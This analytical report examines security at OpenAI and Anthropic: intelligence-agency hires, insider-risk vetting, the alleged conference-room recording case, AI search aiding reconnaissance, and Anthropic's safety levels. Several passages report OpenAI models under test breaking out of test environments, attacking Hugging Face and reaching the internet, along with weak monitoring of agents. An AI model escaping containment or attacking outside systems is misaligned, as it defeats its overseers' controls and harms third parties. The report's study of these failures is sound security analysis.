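A young software company needs someone to secure its laptops, logins and cloud storage long before it needs a counterintelligence specialist. One of its engineers usually handles security part-time until the company hires a security engineer. As it grows, it adds people who test products for flaws, prepare for the audits that business customers demand, and watch for intrusions. It appoints a chief information security officer (CISO) when these people need a manager who can argue with other executives. Companies tend to hire insider-risk investigators late, partly because suspecting a colleague feels strange when everyone knows each other.

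OpenAI hired in a different order. According to The Org's directory entry *Patrick G*, a former FBI supervisor became OpenAI's vice president of corporate security, the department that protects people and buildings, in 2023. OpenAI's advertisement *Technical Insider Risk Investigator*, which appeared on a job site in August 2024, tied the role to the company's "commitment to the White House". This probably refers to July 2023, when OpenAI and six other companies promised the government that they would invest in safeguards against insider threats. OpenAI's first widely reported CISO arrived two months after the advertisement.

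An AI company has good reason to hire an insider-risk specialist early, because it may have a model worth stealing while its staff is still small. A specialist hired after a year of rapid hiring also has to vet many new employees who already have access.

Besides the 2024 posting, the table covers advertisements for two OpenAI jobs, *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator* and *Senior Global Security Investigator*, and two Anthropic jobs, *Insider Risk Investigator* and *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*.

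| Role | Main work | Experience requested |
|---|---|---|
| Technical investigator, OpenAI | Combine data from several systems to find unusual activity, and investigate it with the legal and personnel departments | At least three years in insider threats, cybersecurity or a related field |
| Open-source investigator, OpenAI | Research people and organizations in public records, news and social media | At least three years, with an understanding of foreign intelligence services |
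| Senior investigator, OpenAI | Lead cases that last months and involve computers, buildings and people | At least eight years, and a US security clearance or eligibility for one |
| Insider-risk investigator, Anthropic | Check alerts, analyze logs and interview employees | Five to eight years, including three to five of investigative interviews |
| Threat intelligence lead, Anthropic | Assess threats to the whole company and brief its executives | At least eight years in intelligence or security analysis |

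Anthropic offered $245,000 to $305,000 for its investigator and $220,000 to $275,000 for its intelligence lead. These jobs require different skills. Someone who writes good assessments of a foreign intelligence service may not know how to question an engineer about a midnight download without humiliating her.

### To whom the CISO reports

A CISO who reports to the head of engineering can get problems fixed quickly, but the head of engineering also wants the next model out on time. A general counsel knows the company's legal duties but may see an incident mainly as a liability. A CISO who reports to the chief executive can take concerns to someone with authority over the departments whose shortcuts she has to challenge, provided the chief executive makes time for her. She also needs private access to the board, since the chief executive may be ignoring the risk or, as at Uber, may already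 know what others are concealing.

OpenAI has divided security work among several senior people. As head of security, Matt Knight led security, IT and privacy, according to his SANS Institute profile, and the CISO who joined in 2024 said he would work alongside Knight. More recently, NDTV reported that a product executive had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. That executive can assign engineers to fix security problems, which a former intelligence officer with no engineering staff cannot do. But product leaders are also under the most pressure to release on time, so the CISO should be able to take a disagreement with the executive to someone else.

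Executives are harder to protect. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief of the chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90% of the companies he knew ignored the risk that a spy might ensnare an executive. The recruiter Kathy Lavinder said in the same Straits Times story that "security teams don't have a veto." A security team can at least report to a board member when an executive refuses its advice.

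### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic recruited

In June 2024, retired general Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2024) said he would bring expertise in cybersecurity, including the protection of model weights and the computers used for training. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. The committee's initial members included chief executive Sam Altman, according to OpenAI's announcement of the committee (2024), so it had to advise on decisions one of its members had made. A director like Nakasone can ask management why a security fix is late, but he doesn't investigate employees or run the access system.

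Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's new CISO, came from Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for defense and intelligence agencies. He had spent more than ten years there in senior security roles, including over six as CISO, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. His experience is closer to OpenAI's problem than a general's is, because Palantir also has to protect sensitive work while competing for engineers who can go elsewhere. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist who had founded a security company, joined OpenAI the same year, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*.

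Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. The Financial Times article cited a person familiar with each company's plans.

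Anthropic's national security advisory council often appears in the same news stories, but it was announced for a different purpose. Anthropic (2025) said the members would help it find government uses for its models, deepen its public partnerships and develop industry standards. The eleven founding members included two former senators, former CIA deputy director David Cohen, former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber and two former heads of the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way into the national security market. The council's existence is no evidence that Anthropic guards its own secrets better, though its members may give good advice on spies in private.

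### What former intelligence officers can do

Former officers know how to vet people for risks that an ordinary background check misses. An ordinary check looks for crimes and false degrees. A counterintelligence interviewer also asks who might pressure the candidate, for instance through debts or a relative abroad, and checks whether the candidate's account of the past five years is consistent. The same questions can help expose applicants using false identities, and Anthropic expects such people to keep applying.

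Former intelligence officers also know what recruiting a source looks like from the recruiter's side. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, helps executives recognize encounters in gyms and coffee shops that are staged to look accidental. Officers who handle sources also learn to protect them. An engineer who reports a persistent new friend needs similar protection, because her teammates won't report anything themselves if word of her report spreads. The investigator can give her one person to contact, keep her name out of the case file that others read, and tell her later what came of the report.

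Running a compartment takes practice because it involves more than keeping an access list. Somebody has to decide what information belongs inside, record when each person joins and leaves, and write a version of the results that people outside the compartment may read. An experienced security officer will have seen some compartments so narrow that two teams repeated the same work, and others so broad that they barely restricted access.

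After a theft, a damage assessment establishes what the thief may have learned and what the company must change. Suppose an engineer had access to 2,000 research files, opened 300 and copied 40. The company should treat the 40 as stolen and all 300 as possibly known to the thief, who could have memorized or photographed what he read. The company can replace passwords and move a release date, but if the thief took a training method, which it can't replace, it has to estimate how much of its lead remains and stop trying to hide what a rival already knows. An investigator used to doing damage assessments would probably have searched Linwei Ding's earlier transfers as soon as Google questioned him.

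### Habits that fit badly in a company

An intelligence agency can refuse to employ anyone without a clearance, the government's permission to see classified material, and its employees can go to prison for disclosing that material. A private company has no such system for its commercial secrets, though both laboratories handle clearances for government contracts. In *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, for example, OpenAI advertises for someone to run secure facilities and personnel programs for its government work. Those programs don't cover a researcher who trains a commercial model, and many of her colleagues are foreign citizens who could not normally get a clearance.

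Security staff hired from intelligence and defense agencies may be used to employees who plan to stay for a career and accept slow background checks in return. An AI researcher can quit and start at a rival the next week. If, hypothetically, vetting took four months and the average researcher stayed two years, keeping new researchers idle until they were cleared would waste a sixth of their time at the company. It makes more sense to start them on less sensitive work while the checks continue.

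Interrogation is a poor fit for these startups too. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and a good researcher who feels accused will have other job offers within a month. Agencies also tend to give orders without reasons, because the reasons are classified. Staff who used to be able to read almost everything are likely to work around rules that nobody explains. To explain a rule, the investigator can usually tell staff that a foreign intelligence service has approached employees through fake recruiters, without revealing who reported it.

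Anthropic seems to have anticipated some of this. In one version of its investigator advertisement, posted on a job site, it also asks for at least one or two years of private-sector experience.

### The agencies' own spies

Some of the most damaging insiders in US history worked in intelligence and defense agencies, and official reviews criticized their colleagues and managers as well. This record casts doubt on the assumption that people at these agencies treat secrets more carefully, which is part of the reason companies hire from them.

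| Insider | Period | What the official review found |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow | 1985–1994 | The Senate Intelligence Committee (1994) found that managers tolerated his drinking and poor work, and that the CIA was slow to pursue a colleague's warning about his wealth |
| Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow | 1979–2001, with breaks | The Webster commission (2002) found that FBI staff valued the free flow of information and often saw security as an obstacle |
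| Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who gave secrets to journalists | 2012–2013 | The House Intelligence Committee (2016) put his haul at about 1.5 million documents and said the NSA had still not done enough to prevent another |
| Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard airman who posted secrets online | 2022–2023 | The Air Force inspector general (2023) found that colleagues had noticed him reading intelligence he didn't need, and that some held back details |

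Ames passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. Hanssen never took one in his 25 years at the FBI, and he could search its case files for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The investigators looking for him pursued an innocent CIA officer instead. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba until 2001, had access to the identities of US covert agents as a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026).

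When Robert Hanssen was spying for Moscow from inside the FBI, its agents were used to solving crimes together and sharing what they knew. They disliked compartmentalizing information for the same reason engineers at AI startups do. A recruit's former employer is therefore a poor guide to the recruit's habits. An agent who spent twenty years investigating bank robberies may know less about compartmentalization than a chip designer at Apple.

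Even in Teixeira's military intelligence unit, some of the colleagues who knew most about his behavior kept quiet because they feared security officials might overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by months. Harsh security staff could create the same fear at an AI company, which is another reason to pair monitoring with the supportive practices that the Carnegie Mellon group recommends.

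The cases cannot show that agencies are worse than companies at keeping secrets. Around four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, so the rate of betrayal could be very low despite a few notorious insiders. Agencies also investigate their failures and publish some of the results, while a company may never learn that it lost anything. But the reviews show that clearances, compartments and years of security training leave serious gaps when managers ignore a warning. Three years after Snowden's disclosures, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA still had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access to its systems.

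### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Many of the people a new investigator examines will come from abroad. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to research cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. By June 2024, Google and OpenAI had tightened checks on staff and applicants because of US warnings about Chinese espionage, according to a Financial Times report cited in Vedomosti's *FT* (2024). Some Trump administration officials call AI companies' hiring of Chinese nationals a security weakness, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described growing concern about xenophobia in an industry that relies heavily on people of Asian descent.

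Those who want closer checks can point out that some governments threaten their citizens' relatives at home, which may make it hard for those citizens to refuse their demands. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged with hiding the recording device at OpenAI, is a Saudi national. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer noted that he was not charged with theft or with acting as a foreign agent.

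Nationality is a poor way to choose whom to investigate. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, including 1,600 foreign nationals, and three of its four hidden agents are foreign. Checking only foreigners would put 1,597 loyal people under suspicion and miss the fourth agent. A foreign intelligence service that noticed the pattern would also recruit more citizens. Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Snowden and Teixeira were all US citizens, but US intelligence and defense agencies employ few foreigners, so these cases can't be used to judge whether foreigners pose a higher risk.

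Just Security recommends that companies vet people according to the harm their access could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who could move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards would face far deeper checks, whatever their citizenship. Investigators would look at conduct, such as business ties abroad or continuing contact with a foreign government's agents. This is fairer than a test of nationality, but it still burdens immigrants most. An engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every year will have more to explain than a colleague with parents in Ohio, so the company should tell her what it wants to know and why.

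The law complicates such checks. In California, an employer that orders an investigative report from an outside firm must describe the inquiry to the candidate, get her written permission and let her request a copy. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not show candidates a counterintelligence assessment. But a candidate who never sees the report cannot correct mistakes in it, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check and give companies only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources but give an innocent candidate even less chance to correct a mistake.

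The government can also exclude foreign staff without suspecting any particular person. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person, even one in the United States, to receive two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on June 30. A company that already knows who can reach which model could respond to such an order with less disruption.

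### Closeness to government and the spread of secrecy

When Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, Snowden wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products", according to Roytburg (2024) in Fortune. He believed there was only one reason to appoint a former NSA director. Snowden has his own history with the agency, and the appointment alone doesn't show that OpenAI gives it any data. But the worry is reasonable, because former officials keep friends in government and the same companies sell models to it. Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department in the months before it formed its council. Palazzolo reported in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* that current and former OpenAI employees publicly raised concerns about the company's agreement with the Pentagon. An employee who shares those concerns may hesitate to confide in an investigator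 who came from the CIA.

Companies still need contact with agencies, which may know that a foreign service is targeting a particular laboratory. Companies can limit the danger by sending every government request for data or personnel files through the legal department and forbidding investigators to pass on information informally. The general counsel, not the investigator, should decide when to refer a case to the FBI, except where the law requires a report.

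Secrecy can also spread to matters that have little to do with foreign spies. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* advertises a role that protects unreleased products. Any hardware company has reason to keep its plans from rivals, but investigators who start by looking into stolen weights can end up looking for an employee who described a device to a friend. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the researchers criticized the abrupt firings in a public letter. Whether or not the firings were justified, colleagues may conclude that raising a safety concern is risky.

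In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks criticized a need-to-know culture that kept intelligence agencies from combining what each knew. To limit this problem, an AI company can give every restricted project a written reason and an expiry date, after which the restriction ends unless the project's leader justifies an extension. The company can also require the legal and personnel departments to approve each investigation, and it can tell the board once a year how many investigations concerned foreign intelligence, theft by rivals or conversations with journalists.

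### Whether the hires help

No published study appears to compare AI companies that recruited from intelligence agencies with companies that did not. Counting incidents would be misleading, because companies often hire former intelligence staff after a security scare, and good investigators find thefts that previously went unnoticed. OpenAI discovered the recording device about two days after someone installed it, thirteen months after Mahairas arrived. That was fast, but the company credited its AI models with identifying a suspect, so it is unclear how much its former agents contributed.

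A company could use its own closed cases to compare investigators from intelligence and defense agencies with those from ordinary companies. It could give both groups the same twenty cases with names and outcomes removed, half involving real theft and half involving innocent behavior that looked suspicious, then count how many thieves each group found and how many innocent employees it accused. Twenty cases would be enough to detect only large differences between the groups, but they might show that an investigator suspects every engineer with family abroad before interviewing any of them.

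## OpenAI's move from open access to restricted access, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has restricted access in stages since 2023. The former FBI and CIA staff it hired joined a company that had kept most of its code in one repository and much of its research documentation in shared tools. Outsiders know about the change from court filings, company statements and employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Prosecutors select facts that support their case, OpenAI describes measures it wants credit for, and the employees who talk to reporters are probably those whose warnings had no effect.

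Most of the anonymous evidence comes from two news stories. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a September New York Times story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), draws on interviews and on internal messages the reporters had seen. The Reuters story that NDTV published in November relies mainly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. The two teams may have interviewed some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

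| Date | Event | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2022 | Staff warn leaders and the board about weak security | Anonymous sources |
| 2023 | An outsider takes details of GPT-4, and a researcher's memo warns of Chinese infiltration | Anonymous sources; company statement on what the intruder reached |
| July 2025 | A newspaper reports tenting, biometric doors and systems kept offline by default | Press report; company statement on the reasons |
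| First half of 2026 | Two employees warn that tests of new models lack monitoring | Anonymous sources, with messages reporters saw |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Company statement |
| July 2026 | Outside researchers reach the monorepo | The researchers' own account; company statement thanking them |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on its newest models | Company statement |
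| August 2026 | A quarter of production engineers move to security work | One anonymous source |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models and withholds one from release | Company statement |
| September 30, 2026 | OpenAI finds a recording device | Court filing and company statement |
| November 2026 | Prosecutors describe hundreds of audio files | Court filing |
| November 2026 | OpenAI announces its next security sprint | Company statement |

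### The 2023 intrusion and the first restrictions

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its best model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only chat channels open to the whole company. If both accounts are right, every employee could read those details.

The same year, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three people told Reuters about the memo, which he shared with some board members after the intrusion. Nothing in their account connects the intruder to China or any other government.

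In July 2025, the Financial Times published the first detailed report of tighter controls, which The Decoder summarized in *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The measures included tenting, which limits a project to approved staff, and biometric access controls such as fingerprint readers, which would prevent the badge trick that Linwei Ding allegedly used at Google. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection, which would make it harder for an intruder who reached the model weights to send them out.

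The Decoder linked these measures to accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, which is called distillation. However, a model can be distilled from the answers it gives to customers, and neither tenting nor biometric doors would prevent that. This fits OpenAI's statement that the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a specific incident. OpenAI has fought distillation separately, and its news page *Security* lists a September 2026 post on disrupting a distillation campaign.

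### Outsiders in the monorepo

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed.

That month three researchers at the security firm Hacktron also broke into OpenAI, with the help of an AI model from its rival Anthropic. They took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, said the flaw could also have given him full access to the company's Slack. He thought OpenAI still worked like a startup because it relied on other companies' software for critical systems.

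Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A spokesperson thanked them and said the company had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The researchers are selling a product and benefit from describing a famous victim, but in these reports OpenAI did not dispute that they got in.

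### What employees said and what OpenAI replied

The table sets the main warnings in the two stories against the company's answers.

| Warning | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work (five people) | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and the monorepo holds neither the weights nor other critical details of the models |
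| Much research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where a determined attacker could find it (five people) | The company has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the five confirmed |
| Staff changed internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing models, without always checking them for security problems (three people) | The company now reviews its internal tools regularly |
| Executives rejected a request for better monitoring because tests had to finish in time for a release (two employees) | Staff can report concerns through internal channels, and the company takes them seriously |

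The first warning and its reply can both be true. OpenAI may keep its weights and best methods in separate repositories, while an outsider could still learn from the monorepo which projects exist, who works on them and how the surrounding software fits together. Whether that matters depends on what OpenAI counts as a critical detail. An independent reviewer could settle the question by searching the monorepo for traces of a sample of valuable training methods.

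OpenAI says that it "now" conducts regular reviews of its internal tools, which does not contradict the claim that it once failed to. Its reply on monitoring is the least satisfying, because the two employees had already raised the problem with top executives. *Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI's earlier account of its security program, also said that the company was investing in controls to quickly detect harmful behavior by AI agents. According to the employees, the company did not act on this publicly stated priority when a release date was close.

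### The device in the conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says someone had installed it about two days earlier. Staff found it during a routine check, according to a Financial Times story cited in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

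The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows who installed the device. OpenAI said it used its AI models to identify the person responsible. By early October the room had a camera, which recorded the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly checking behind the television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Later the same day, security staff found his identification and a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

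The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi national and permanent US resident, on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried. The October 27 indictment charges him with intercepting conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that he is not charged with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage.

In an October filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors left the motive open, writing that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also said a member of the Saudi royal family had urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested. He earned $385,000 a year and had received a stock grant worth $2.2 million, according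 to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, so poor pay is an unlikely motive.

His lawyers answer that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They have described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no malicious intent. Prosecutors treated his one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12 as a sign that he meant to flee. The defense replied that he had booked the flight before he learned of the investigation and had a US citizenship interview in November.

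The press accounts do not give the date of the ticket purchase, which would help to settle that point. Prosecutors added more serious allegations in a filing on November 23. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors also described AI-generated transcripts, uploads to an online storage service and a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership. At least one recording allegedly captured a meeting with a foreign government.

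The week before, prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets. On November 24 the judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on January 20, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

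Staff found this recorder after two days, but if the November allegations are true, someone had already been recording meetings for weeks, and OpenAI's security performed worse than the quick discovery suggests. According to CNA, OpenAI said in October that it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. Its strongest controls protect those assets but do little to protect a plan that executives discuss aloud or a training method short enough to explain in one meeting.

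### How AI search exposes what was only hard to find

According to the FBI complaint, Alfozan asked an AI tool about meeting rooms and their calendars for about a month, until September 16. Prosecutors say he also asked about OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited on September 9, he allegedly asked for internal context on the meeting, such as Slack messages. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that investigators reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". According to a court filing described by NDTV, he used the tool to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

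Many companies unintentionally rely on obscurity: information is open to all staff but stays fairly private because few people know where to look. Suppose the details of a minister's visit are scattered across a room calendar, a travel note and four chat threads, in a company with 5,000 channels. An employee from another department might search for days, but an AI assistant with the same access could collect all six pieces in a minute. Her permissions haven't changed, but the number of people who can in practice learn about the visit has risen from perhaps a dozen to the whole staff.

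AI agents help outsiders as much as insiders. People familiar with OpenAI's monorepo told Reuters that it was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers in the past, but agents can now sort through that much material. An attacker who steals an ordinary engineer's account no longer needs the engineer's knowledge of the code.

A common safeguard is to let the assistant open only files that the person asking can already open. This prevents new access but doesn't fix permissions that were already too broad. A company should therefore remove excess permissions before it turns the assistant on. It should also keep executive calendars, travel plans and records of government meetings out of the assistant's general index, because a spy could combine records that may look harmless alone to work out which room to bug and when.

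The tool also helps the defender, because people type what they want to know in plain words. Suppose 4,000 employees each ask 400 questions a month, and software wrongly flags one innocent question in 1,000 as unrelated to the person's job. That makes 1,600 false alarms a month, too many to investigate individually. But if the company looks only at people with at least four flags in a month, only about three innocent employees would reach that threshold by chance. An insider who asked 30 suspicious questions, each with a 20% chance of being flagged, would have about an 88% chance of reaching it. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats flags as independent. Someone who has just moved to a new job might collect a dozen flags in a week, so an investigator should begin by asking the employee's manager what the employee is working on.

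The questions don't seem to have alerted OpenAI in time. They allegedly stopped on September 16, and a check of the room found the recorder two weeks later.

### The response since August 2026

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's security plan in *The Defender's Window*. The plan has four parts. AI models check code changes before engineers deploy them, sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and search the company's systems for routes an attacker could use, such as accounts with too many permissions. The fourth part is conventional security: least privilege, isolated networks, and designs in which several independent controls must fail before a catastrophe can occur.

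Most of this plan works without asking researchers to behave differently. But an AI system that searches the whole company for weaknesses needs to read much of the company's internal information, and it produces a list of flaws that would be useful to any attacker. OpenAI should guard that system and its output as closely as the model weights.

The company also tightened its rules for testing models by introducing stricter isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities.

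Also in August, the product executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. If the remaining engineers work at the same speed, a product that would have taken 12 weeks now takes 16. Reuters did not report how long the reassignment will last. In November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint", a short period of concentrated work. Like Microsoft's security push in 2002, a sprint can fix existing flaws but cannot prevent new ones.

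Payments to outside researchers were still small that summer. The $6,500 for Hacktron is less than a week of Alfozan's salary, and three people had done the work. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, received $500 for reporting a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. Larger bounties would draw more skilled people to the search and give them less reason to sell their findings elsewhere, but they help only if someone reads the reports. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, told the Times that his report languished in the official program until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well.

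### Controls, habits and the causes of change

OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, as even one of its anonymous critics agrees, but some of its controls have failed. The company reportedly kept internal systems offline by default in 2025, yet in September 2026 it disclosed that a model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. The default may have covered the systems that hold model weights but not those used for training and testing. Even so, a company that announces such a rule needs to check regularly where it applies.

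There is less evidence about habits, and it is mixed. Employees modified test tools without checking them, and word of a serious flaw reached the right engineers through friendships because the official channel was slow. By Westrum's standard, the first response to Hacktron was bad because a senior leader criticized the people who brought the news, though he did apologize. Somebody at OpenAI was also checking conference rooms carefully enough to look behind a television. The example set by top leaders matters too. Employees told the Times that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If that is accurate, staff have fewer chances to see him follow the rules.

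OpenAI could measure some of this. It could publish how long a report takes to reach the team that can fix the flaw, and what share of serious reports arrive through personal contacts. If reports reached that team faster and almost no serious ones came through personal contacts, the official channel would be working.

The timing suggests that incidents influenced OpenAI more than warnings did. Staff raised concerns before the end of 2022, and Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023, but the reported transfer of a quarter of the production engineers came only in August 2026, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's intrusion. Still, earlier warnings may have had some effect, because tenting and the other controls reported in 2025 followed no public disaster. Press accounts may also understate the effect of warnings, because reporters hear mostly about those that managers ignored.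 An employee whose advice the company took has little reason to contact them.

In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Months earlier, according to the two employees, executives had prioritized the schedule when staff raised a similar concern. The summer's incidents had probably made such warnings more credible and a disaster easier to imagine.

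### Whether competition forbids slowing down

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Some of the five people who spoke to Reuters similarly said that OpenAI's managers seemed more concerned with keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than with security. The two employees were reportedly told that tests had to move quickly so that models could come out on time, which also supports DePue's claim.

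That claim is not true in every case, though. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed development to meet its own standards for monitoring and security. It paused Astra model work that did not meet stricter controls and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. In September it paused training of its most advanced models and then gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each decision delayed OpenAI while rivals could keep working.

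A narrower version of DePue's claim still holds. He was writing about protection from national adversaries, whereas OpenAI accepted the pauses mainly because its own models had broken out of their test environments. Better isolation helps against both dangers, but nobody has reported that OpenAI delayed a model because too many employees could read about it or because a spy might be on the staff. The closest reported case is the transfer of engineers in August, which has one anonymous source. Officials and the public were also watching closely at the time of the pauses, so continuing at full speed would have had its own disadvantages.

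His claim would face a harder test if OpenAI discovered, in a quiet month, that several hundred people had unnecessary access to a valuable training method, and that revoking that access would delay the next model by three weeks. No outsider would know about the problem, and a rival might release first. A company could decide in advance who has the authority to accept such a delay, and record each time that person refuses one.

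## Anthropic and Meta compared with OpenAI

Anthropic tried to decide in advance how it would respond as its models became more dangerous. In September 2023, about two years after its founding, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that promised stronger security for more capable models. Despite this early promise, it went through an overhaul in April 2026, when it paused most new product features and moved engineers to security. Meta instead closed off one laboratory inside a much larger company.

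### Anthropic's promises and deadlines

The policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level, ASL-3, which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its security measures include two-person authorization for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

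Under a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second on outbound data, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model but less than a second to send a two-page description of a training method.

ASL-3 is also weaker than defense-grade security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says the aim is strong protection against "most attackers" and that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

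Anthropic introduced the roadmap in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. It now publishes dated goals in the roadmap and assesses the dangers of its own models in regular Risk Reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Nathan Calvin's objection that the rewrite abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The roadmap's entries are "public goals" and bind the company less than commitments would, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will still force departments to cooperate on work that none could finish alone.

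The table lists the main security goals, using the roadmap and its archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Deadline | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Done |
| List what work under extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
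| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced a model's output | September 30, 2026 | Done |
| Record all critical AI development centrally and use AI to look for threats, including insiders | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with data centers and platform security added in October |

Anthropic announced the four-and-a-half-month delay ten days before the original deadline, explaining that it needed the people for the last goal in the table. It also doubted that isolated networks, which RAND's top level requires, were feasible within one or two years. By October, it was planning to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It had built prototypes to measure how much such conditions slow people down, but its October update doesn't give a figure, which is the result other AI companies could use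 most.

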